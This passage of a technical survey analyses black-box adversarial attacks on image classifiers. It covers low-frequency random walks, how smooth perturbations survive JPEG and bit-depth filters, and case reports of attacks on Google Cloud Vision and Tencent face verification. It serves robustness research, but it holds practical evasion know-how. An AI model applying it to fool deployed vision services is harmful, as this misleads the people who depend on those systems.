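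Brunner and colleagues had no time to add the mask. They also did not enter a version with the surrogate alone, so the contest measures what a surrogate adds to Perlin noise but not what it achieves without the noise.

They argue that the biased walk uses surrogates more efficiently than direct transfer does, because it beat most entries that relied on larger collections of carefully trained networks. The third-placed targeted attack used eleven surrogates, but the winning attack used only two, a ResNet-34 and a ResNet-152, and no random walk. It computed adversarial examples on these networks with three gradient-based methods and kept the closest one that fooled the target. The same team won the robust-model track and trained its surrogates the same way as its winning model, so the surrogates probably closely resembled at least one of the five target models. An attacker with surrogates this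 similar to the target may gain little from a random walk.

The second-placed untargeted attack, a version of the Evolutionary Attack by Shuyu Cheng and Yinpeng Dong, also used smooth noise. For each proposal, they drew 10 × 10 random values per colour channel, or 300 in total instead of 12,288, and enlarged them to 40 × 40 pixels. They left the border of the picture unchanged because they assumed that changes to the main object were more useful than changes to its surroundings. The attack also started from an adversarial example computed on the organisers' ResNet-50 and learned a variance for each random value, so one cannot tell from its rank how much the smooth noise contributed.

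### Filters in front of the network

Adversarial training takes a lot of computation. Cleaning each image before it reaches the network is a defence that takes less. *Keeping the Bad Guys Out* (2017) proposed doing this with JPEG compression, because JPEG discards detail that people do not notice and adversarial noise is often as hard to notice. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) found that both formats help mainly by suppressing high frequencies.

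Guo and colleagues tested their low-frequency walk, LF-BA, against two filters in front of ResNet-50. One was JPEG compression at quality 75, and the other reduced each colour value to 3 bits, which leaves 8 levels instead of 256. They ran untargeted attacks on 1,000 images that the network classified correctly after filtering. The unbiased walk made no progress against either filter, whereas LF-BA, which used no information about which filter was in place, reduced the average squared error to about 0.001 after 30,000 queries.

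Both walks received labels from the complete system, filter included. The unbiased walk therefore had the same kind of feedback as LF-BA, but its proposals did not survive the filter well enough to make use of it. JPEG explains this most clearly. The format works in four steps:

1. Divide the image into blocks of 8 × 8 pixels.
2. Apply the cosine transform to each block, which gives 64 coefficients.
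3. Divide each coefficient by a step size and round it to a whole number. The step sizes are generally larger for finer waves.
4. To display the image, multiply by the step sizes again and invert the transform.

At quality 75, the usual JPEG implementation rounds the brightness coefficient for a block's average to a multiple of 8, and the one for its finest diagonal wave to a multiple of 50. A squared error of 0.001 means a typical change of 8 grey levels out of 255. If the perturbation is white noise, each coefficient also changes by about 8. In a block with little fine detail, the finest coefficient is rounded to zero unless it changes by more than 25, which happens in about one block in 500. But if a smooth perturbation brightens the whole block by 8 levels, the coefficient for the average changes by 64, or eight full steps, and rounding hardly affects it.

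LF-BA's noise is close to this second case. At $r = 1/8$, its finest wave along either axis completes less than half a cycle across a JPEG block, so nearly all of its energy is in the coefficients that JPEG preserves best. A filter that removed these coefficients would also remove the shapes and shades the network needs to recognise the picture.

By contrast, reducing the bit depth rounds each colour value independently of its neighbours. With 8 allowed values, the gap between them is about 36 grey levels. If a smooth perturbation brightens a textured patch by 8 grey levels, about 22% of the values in the patch cross a rounding threshold and jump by 36, so the patch still becomes about 8 grey levels brighter on average. With white noise, some values jump up and others jump down, and the changes largely cancel over the patch. The filter thus preserves broad changes in brightness but replaces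 a finely tuned pattern with coarse rounding errors.

Step length may account for part of LF-BA's advantage. At a squared error of 0.001, the unbiased walk's starting step of $\delta = 0.01$ changes a typical value by 0.08 grey levels. With 3-bit colour, that would move fewer than one value in 500 across a threshold, while LF-BA's step of 0.2 would move about one in 28. The unbiased walk can lengthen its steps when most of them succeed, so step length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but the test does not separate its effect from that of frequency.

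The filters also remained partly effective against LF-BA. Without a filter, LF-BA needed an average of 2,926 queries to reach a squared error of about 0.0003. With a filter, it used ten times as many queries and ended with an error three times as large. These defences would still be a serious obstacle to an attacker limited to 1,000 queries, although Guo and colleagues write that low frequencies circumvent them.

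JPEG compression remains effective against attacks that do not take it into account. *MissClick* (2026) attacked models that choose where to click on a screenshot. Compression at quality 75 reduced the success rate of its untargeted attack from 75% to below 21% on one model and from 73% to below 17% on another. The attack images were optimised without the filter, so, according to the paper, the result does not show how well compression would work against an attacker who optimises through it. A label-only walk optimises through the filter automatically whenever the filter is part of the system it queries, but it still needs proposals that the filter lets through.

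### Commercial services

Google Cloud Vision, an online image-recognition service, returns a ranked list of concepts for each picture. Guo and colleagues counted an attack on it as successful if the new top concept had not been on the original list and the squared error was at most 0.001. In one example, the top concept changed from "dog breed" to "close-up". They considered the low-frequency perturbation reasonably unobtrusive after 1,000 queries, while the unbiased walk had not found a small enough perturbation after 8,000. Brunner and colleagues also attacked this service and reported convincing perturbations after a few hundred queries.

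These are case reports, and neither paper gives a success rate for the service. Researchers tend to publish examples that worked, so the query counts may be lower than is typical. The criterion for success is also lenient, since "close-up" may be an accurate description of a photo of a dog. The cases show that smooth proposals can work on a model whose design and training data the attacker does not know. But one or two pictures are too few to establish how much of the saving is due to the prior, because the results of a random walk depend partly on chance.

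Dong and colleagues tried the Evolutionary Attack on Tencent's face verification service, which checks whether two photos show the same person. On ten pairs of photos, the attack produced less distortion on average than the Boundary Attack. This attack combines smooth noise with learned variances and a random choice of which values to change, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed. The trials on both companies' services date from 2018 and 2019. Providers can replace the model behind a service, so the query counts apply only to the versions tested.

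## Frequency-controlled experiments: where adversarial directions lie

A low-frequency block has fewer dimensions than the full image space and contains only smooth patterns, so a saving in queries could come from either property. Geometry suggests that having fewer dimensions is not enough by itself, because on a flat boundary, restricting proposals to a random subspace leaves their typical alignment unchanged. To test this on real networks, researchers have compared noise and attacks confined to different frequency bands.

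### Random noise at different frequency ratios

Guo and colleagues measured how often random noise fools ResNet-50 without any search. They drew noise of a fixed length from DCT blocks of different sizes and added it to 1,000 ImageNet images. Longer noise fooled the network more often at every frequency ratio. At equal length, noise from the block at $r = 1/8$ worked best and white noise ($r = 1$) worst. The ratio $r = 1/8$ was also best when the results for all lengths up to 20 (a typical change of 13 grey levels) were combined.

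Each draw in this test is a single guess, so a small block can do better only if its directions are better on average, not because it is quicker to explore. The test also avoids the differences in step rules that complicate the comparison between LF-BA and the unbiased walk.

Its weakness is that it probably ranks the ratios on unusually easy images. If the boundary is flat, white noise of length 20 has a fair chance of crossing it only when the image lies within about 0.05 of it. Gradient-based attacks on the same network had to move images an average distance of about 2. The best ratio for images that close to a boundary may not be the best for the others.

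### How much of the boundary normal is smooth

The same paper contains the figures for a rough estimate of how much of the boundary normal a low-frequency block captures. With the Carlini–Wagner attack confined to $r = 1/8$, the mean squared error was $6.94 \times 10^{-5}$, compared with $2.78 \times 10^{-5}$ without the restriction, and the attack succeeded on every image in both cases. On a flat boundary, the smallest squared error inside a block is the unrestricted one divided by the captured share $\gamma$, so

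$$\gamma \approx \frac{2.78 \times 10^{-5}}{6.94 \times 10^{-5}} \approx 0.40.$$

A random subspace of the same size would capture about 1/64 (0.016). The attack would need an average L2 distance of about 16.4 there, compared with the 3.2 it needed in the low-frequency block.

Guo and colleagues did not measure this share, and the calculation has several weaknesses. It divides one average by another, so images with large errors count most. It assumes that the attack finds the smallest perturbation in both cases and that there is a single flat boundary. A restricted attack may reach the region of a different class, which would make the share look too large. The calculation also describes the boundary's normal near the original image, while a random walk spends most of its queries further away.

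Their figures for smaller blocks show that such averages can mislead. The error was $1.61 \times 10^{-4}$ at $r = 1/16$ and slightly lower, $1.56 \times 10^{-4}$, at $r = 1/32$. The $r = 1/32$ block lies inside the $r = 1/16$ block, so it cannot allow a smaller perturbation on the same images. Its average is probably lower because it covers only the 56% of images on which the attack succeeded, which were presumably the easier ones.

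The estimate also doesn't fully match the random-noise test. It gives a typical alignment of 0.017 at $r = 1/16$ and 0.013 at $r = 1/8$, so the smaller block should have done better, but $r = 1/8$ did best. The QEBA study reported a captured share of only 0.25 for a subspace with four times as many dimensions. The value of 0.40 may therefore be too high, but even a quarter of it would be more than six times the share of a random subspace.

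In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018) computed the gradient of the loss for 5,000 ImageNet images, averaged each gradient over square tiles, and measured the cosine between the tiled version and the original. Averaging over tiles projects the gradient onto a subspace, so the squared cosine is the share of the gradient's squared norm that the subspace captures. For a random direction, tiles $k$ pixels wide would capture $1/k^2$ on average. Ilyas et al. found that neighbouring gradient values tend to be similar, and built an attack that searches over tiles.

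The attack by Ilyas and colleagues uses the model's loss instead of its label, but it gives a clean test of smoothness on an undefended network, Inception-v3. They compared two versions that both reuse earlier gradient estimates, only one of which uses tiles. On images that an older attack could also fool within 10,000 queries, the tiles reduced the average number of queries under an L2 limit from 2,421 to 999, a factor of 2.4. Under a limit on the largest change to any value, the reduction was a factor of 1.7. Brunner and colleagues call the tile prior essentially a low-frequency bias like their own.

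A gradient can be concentrated without being sparse. Ilyas and colleagues decided against compressed sensing, a technique for recovering signals with few non-zero components, because they knew of no such structure in loss gradients. Li, Ji and colleagues (2020) do use it in *Projection & Probability-Driven Black-Box Attack*, assuming that an attacker can build the perturbation from a few frequencies. The two positions are compatible because an attacker may find an adequate perturbation among the low frequencies even if about 60% of the normal lies elsewhere, as the estimate above implies.

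### Bands of equal size

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker tested size and frequency separately in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*. They used a gradient-based attack with momentum and a mask that limits which DCT waves the perturbation can contain. With 128 × 128 of the 299 × 299 coefficients, each mask keeps 18.3% of the dimensions:

| Mask | Coefficients kept in each colour channel |
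|---|---|
| Low | Both indices up to 128 |
| Middle | Larger index between about 191 and 230 |
| High | Larger index above about 270 |
| Random | Randomly chosen rows and columns, averaged over three draws |

The random mask controls for size. If smaller spaces were easier to attack, the random mask should have helped as much as the low mask. But the low mask beat the other three in every setting, including untargeted and targeted attacks, defended and undefended models, and masks of four sizes. Blurring the perturbation, or shrinking it and then enlarging it, gave similar results to the low mask.

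The experiment is less informative about which low frequencies matter most. The "middle" mask starts at 64% of the highest frequency, where photographs contain almost only fine texture. With the smallest masks (32 × 32 coefficients), the low band ends at 11% of the range and the middle band is a thin strip at about 70%. No mask isolates the frequencies just above the low band, so the results cannot show whether the best cutoff is 1/8 or 1/3.

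Sharma and colleagues also compared the low mask with no mask, and the result depended on the model. On NASNet, an undefended ImageNet network, the low mask did worse than the unrestricted attack. It also did not help perturbations transfer from one undefended network to another. On an adversarially trained network, it helped in attacks with one gradient step and in targeted attacks with ten, but not in untargeted attacks with ten.

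The low-frequency mask helped most when images passed through a filter before reaching the adversarially trained network. The filters came from the four best defences in a 2017 competition. The winner, a trained denoiser, gave no extra protection against low-frequency perturbations. The mask also helped untargeted attacks, but not targeted ones, transfer to these defended models.

On CIFAR-10, restricting the frequencies only hurt. The target was an adversarially trained network, and each image has 32 × 32 coefficients per channel:

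| Coefficients kept per channel | Share of dimensions | Success with the target's own gradients | Success of perturbations transferred from a similar model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | All | 54.6% | 38.1% |
| 24 × 24 | 56% | 48.1% | 33.1% |
| 16 × 16 | 25% | 46.4% | 28.8% |
| 8 × 8 | 6% | 37.0% | 25.4% |
| 4 × 4 | 1.6% | 26.5% | 20.0% |

The network misclassifies 12.9% of images without any attack, and the success rates may include these images. The test also had no middle, high or random masks, so it shows that removing frequencies weakens the attack, but not whether low frequencies work better than others on CIFAR-10.

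### Why a restriction can hurt one attack and help another

These results seem to conflict with the finding that random walks need fewer queries when they use low-frequency noise, which researchers measured mostly on undefended networks. If low frequencies do not help a gradient-based attack on such a network, why do they help the Boundary Attack?

An attack with gradients already knows the best direction. A restriction can only take part of that direction away, so what matters is whether a good direction still exists inside the block. A random search has to find a direction by chance, so what matters is how common good directions are. The captured shares estimated from Guo and colleagues' errors illustrate the difference. For a step of given length towards a flat boundary, the depth gained would be:

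| Waves allowed | Share of dimensions | Estimated share of the normal | Gradient step, relative to no restriction | Random step, relative to white noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $r = 1/16$ | 0.4% | 0.17 | 0.42 | 6.6 |
| Between $r = 1/16$ and $r = 1/8$ | 1.2% | 0.23 | 0.48 | 4.4 |
| All finer waves | 98.4% | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A gradient-based attack would do best with the fine waves, which together hold most of the normal, but a random search would do worst with them because that share is spread over 148,176 dimensions. Adversarial directions on this network therefore exist at high frequencies too, but they are much denser at low ones.

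A random search does not need an especially good direction. Ilyas and colleagues gave a one-step attack the correct gradient sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. It still fooled the classifier on more than 60% of ImageNet images, with each value changing by 5% of its range.

The flat-boundary argument does not explain why the low mask helped gradient attacks on defended models, since on a flat boundary no restriction can help an attacker who knows the gradient. On these models, the gradient at the original image must be a poor guide to what happens a full step away. Its low-frequency part may be more reliable over that distance, which would fit with the benefit being clearest in single-step attacks. When the defense filters the image, there is also a simpler reason, which is that an unrestricted attack uses part of its permitted change on detail that the filter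 removes.

### The role of the training data

Low frequencies could be special because of how networks process images or because of the images they are trained on. Guo and colleagues leaned towards the second explanation. In *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (2020), Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested it by changing the training images.

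They measured the margin, the smallest perturbation that changes the label, within small DCT blocks at successively higher frequencies. On a flat boundary, a block with a small margin holds a large share of the normal, so this is another form of the captured-share calculation. On ImageNet and MNIST, margins were small at low frequencies and large at high ones, while on CIFAR-10 they were much more even. The differences between blocks disappeared when the blocks came from a random set of directions instead of the DCT.

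In the key experiment, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues swapped coarse and fine content in each training image by reversing its table of DCT coefficients in both directions. They then trained new networks on the reversed images. On MNIST and ImageNet, the small margins moved to the high frequencies. If the networks had a built-in preference for smooth patterns, the small margins would have stayed at the low frequencies. The new margins were not an exact mirror image of the old ones, though, so the architecture or the training method may still have some influence.

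In a second experiment, they removed information instead of moving it, training a network on CIFAR-10 images that contained only the lowest 16 × 16 frequency coefficients. This network became almost insensitive to high-frequency perturbations, yet lost only about 3% accuracy on the original images. By contrast, a network trained on the original images classified only 27.45% of the filtered ones correctly, because it had learned to use fine detail that was largely unnecessary for accuracy.

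Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, reached a similar conclusion by attacking one frequency at a time. Normally trained CIFAR-10 networks were most vulnerable at high frequencies, while ImageNet networks were most vulnerable at low and middle ones. The pattern was the same for ResNet-18 and VGG-16.

Maiya and colleagues also trained networks on images from which they had randomly removed 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. This supports the idea that ImageNet networks depend on coarse content, but it doesn't establish how easily an attacker can exploit those frequencies. The researchers warn against drawing conclusions about adversarial examples from filtering images, because low frequencies are closely tied to the correct labels.

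Sharma and colleagues instead attribute the CIFAR-10 result to the small size of the images, which they think do not have a rich enough spectrum for low frequencies to stand out. This has some support, since the finest DCT wave in a CIFAR-10 image has index 31 and the block at $r = 1/8$ on a 224-pixel image reaches index 27. A "high" frequency on CIFAR-10 can therefore describe a feature of the same size, relative to the picture, as a "low" frequency on ImageNet. But size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the pattern remained similar when Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet pictures and trained new networks on them.

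The right frequency range for an attack depends on the target's training data. A smooth prior should save fewer queries on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet, and in Shi and colleagues' comparison, BBA was only slightly ahead of the unbiased walk on CIFAR-10. The attacker usually does not know the training data of a commercial service, but if the service classifies ordinary photographs, ImageNet is probably the better guide.

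### What adversarial training changes

Smooth noise worked well in the 2018 contest against adversarially trained networks that had no filter, possibly because of their margins. In the networks that Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues examined, adversarial training increased the margins overall, and most at high frequencies. Low frequencies then account for a larger share of the remaining sensitivity, so a low-frequency prior should save more queries than on an ordinary network.

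Sharma and colleagues describe defended ImageNet models as roughly as vulnerable to low-frequency perturbations as undefended ones, but Maiya and colleagues found that adversarial training made ImageNet networks more robust at all frequencies. The training methods may explain the difference, since Sharma and colleagues tested ensemble adversarial training, an early method that uses perturbations computed on other networks.

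Sharma and colleagues left open whether low-frequency robustness is inherently hard to achieve or whether adversarial training rarely produces low-frequency examples. The second explanation is wrong on CIFAR-10, where Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that the perturbations used during training had nearly all their energy at low frequencies, although the margins grew most at high ones. Low-frequency robustness can also be trained: Maiya and colleagues trained networks on low-frequency perturbations, and the networks resisted such attacks on all three datasets. A defender can therefore take away some of the advantage of smooth proposals. On ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet, however, putting more weight on low frequencies reduced accuracy on clean images as it increased robustness.

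### The upper part of the low frequencies

In *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024) argue that the lowest frequency band is not the most important. They used wavelet packets, which split an image into a lower and an upper frequency band and then split each band again, giving eight bands after three rounds. For each band, they measured the cosine between a clean image and its adversarial version, and treated a low cosine as a sign of a strong perturbation.

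Across three datasets, four networks and two gradient-based attacks, the average cosine was 0.9996 in the lowest-frequency band and 0.647 in the next band up, the lowest average of the eight bands. The researchers concluded that adversarial perturbations are concentrated in the upper part of the low-frequency range.

This measure compares the perturbation with the clean image's content in each band, and a photograph has far more content in the lowest band. If the perturbation is at right angles to the clean content, the two cosines correspond to perturbations about 3% and 118% as strong as that content. The lowest band would then contain the larger perturbation if its clean content were more than about 42 times as strong as the other band's, but the cosines alone do not show whether it is.

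The choice of attacks also affects the results. Both attacks use only the sign of each gradient value, which moves some low-frequency energy into high frequencies, as Maiya and colleagues point out. Both also follow gradients, so they show where an attacker with access to gradients puts the perturbation, which can differ from where a random search should look.

Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence on this with their own attack, which changes random coefficients in chosen bands and keeps the changes that lower the model's confidence. Against ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the results were:

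| Bands searched | Success rate | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest band | 95.5% | 182 |
| Band just above it | 63.7% | 263 |
| A band from the upper half of the spectrum | 82.2% | 219 |
| Lowest band and the band just above it | 98.2% | 271 |
| Lowest band and the upper-half band | 98.7% | 216 |
| All three | 99.5% | 235 |

The lowest band had the best success rate and query count of any single band, although its cosine was the highest. With the other two bands added, the attack fooled a further 4% of images, which fits the idea that some images need finer detail. The higher average may partly reflect those harder images. The attack did not search the remaining five bands, so the table does not contradict the finding that CIFAR-10 networks are vulnerable at the highest frequencies.

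The study also describes its main finding inconsistently. According to the abstract, the perturbations are in the high-frequency components of low-frequency bands, but according to the conclusion they are in the lower-frequency components of high-frequency bands. The results are better evidence for starting with a low cutoff and raising it during the attack than for skipping the lowest band.

### Sensitivity of individual networks

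In 2026, Liu and colleagues measured a classifier's sensitivity to noise at different frequencies as the basis for DPAttack's starting direction. They divided 1,000 ImageNet images into 8 × 8 pixel blocks and applied the cosine transform to each block. They then added noise to one of the 64 frequencies at a time and recorded how much the classifier's loss changed. Sensitivity generally fell as frequency increased, but with some ups and downs.

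They also compared each network's sensitivity with how strongly the clean images vary at each frequency. If networks respond to the frequencies that photographs contain, the two should rise and fall together. The correlations were:

| Channel | ViT-B-32 | ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained WideResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Blue colour difference | 0.93 | 0.91 | −0.17 |
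| Red colour difference | 0.88 | 0.96 | −0.41 |

Most of the correlations between network sensitivity and image statistics are high, but ResNet-50 showed none in the brightness channel. This exception is important because all three networks respond much more to brightness than to colour. Liu and colleagues nevertheless describe the correlation as strong for standard networks, including ResNet-50. The negative correlations for the adversarially trained network matter less because they concern only colour.

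The correlation of 0.03 need not contradict the success of smooth noise on ResNet-50, because a correlation over all 64 coefficients of an 8 × 8 block is a poor test of the few that smooth noise mainly uses. At $r = 1/8$, even the finest waves in LF-BA's noise complete less than half a cycle along either side of the block, so nearly all of the noise's energy is in four coefficients, those for the block's average and the three coarsest waves.

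Networks also differ in their most sensitive frequency. When Liu and colleagues built the starting direction from ResNet-50's single most sensitive frequency, the success rate against ResNet-50 rose by 8.5 percentage points at 50 queries and by 5 points at 500. Against ViT, the same choice lowered the success rate by as much as 21 points. Both networks classify ImageNet pictures, so the data alone do not determine the details of the sensitivity curve. An attacker who does not know the architecture is safer with a broad low-frequency prior than with a narrow one.

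They also found that among the 2% of gradient values with the largest magnitude, the sign changed at almost every pixel in convolutional networks and about every two pixels in vision transformers. This can be consistent with the smooth gradients that Ilyas and colleagues found, because a gradient can have sharp local peaks on top of a weaker, smooth background. If its values followed a normal distribution, the largest 2% would account for only about 14% of its squared length. Smooth random noise can align with the background but not with the peaks. To exploit the peaks, an attacker needs either a great many queries or a surrogate whose gradient has peaks in the same places.

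### Visibility at equal distance

Researchers usually compare biased and unbiased walks at equal L2 distance, which treats all frequencies alike, although people are more sensitive to some frequencies than others. When someone looks at a patch of sky, white noise largely averages out, but a smooth blotch of the same strength remains visible. An attacker who needs the change to go unnoticed may therefore gain less from smooth noise than expected from the query counts.

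Sharma and colleagues found that when each value could change by up to 16/255, the limit in the 2017 competition, low-frequency perturbations were visible but perturbations without a frequency restriction were not. The visible perturbations did not change what the picture appeared to show, so a standing woman still looked like a standing woman. Maiya and colleagues write that low-frequency perturbations are imperceptible on larger datasets. This is compatible with Sharma's finding because their standard limit for ImageNet was 4/255, a quarter as large.

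Zhang and colleagues also criticise the L2 distance as a measure of visibility. They divide it by the number of changed values, so that a conspicuous patch scores worse than a faint change across the whole image. The adjusted measure still does not distinguish low-frequency noise from white noise, because both change nearly every value and so get the same score at equal L2 distance.

If a smooth perturbation had to be half as long as white noise to be equally hard to see, then under the flat-boundary estimate the walk would need about four times as many queries. That would cancel LF-BA's 3.6-fold saving in the median.
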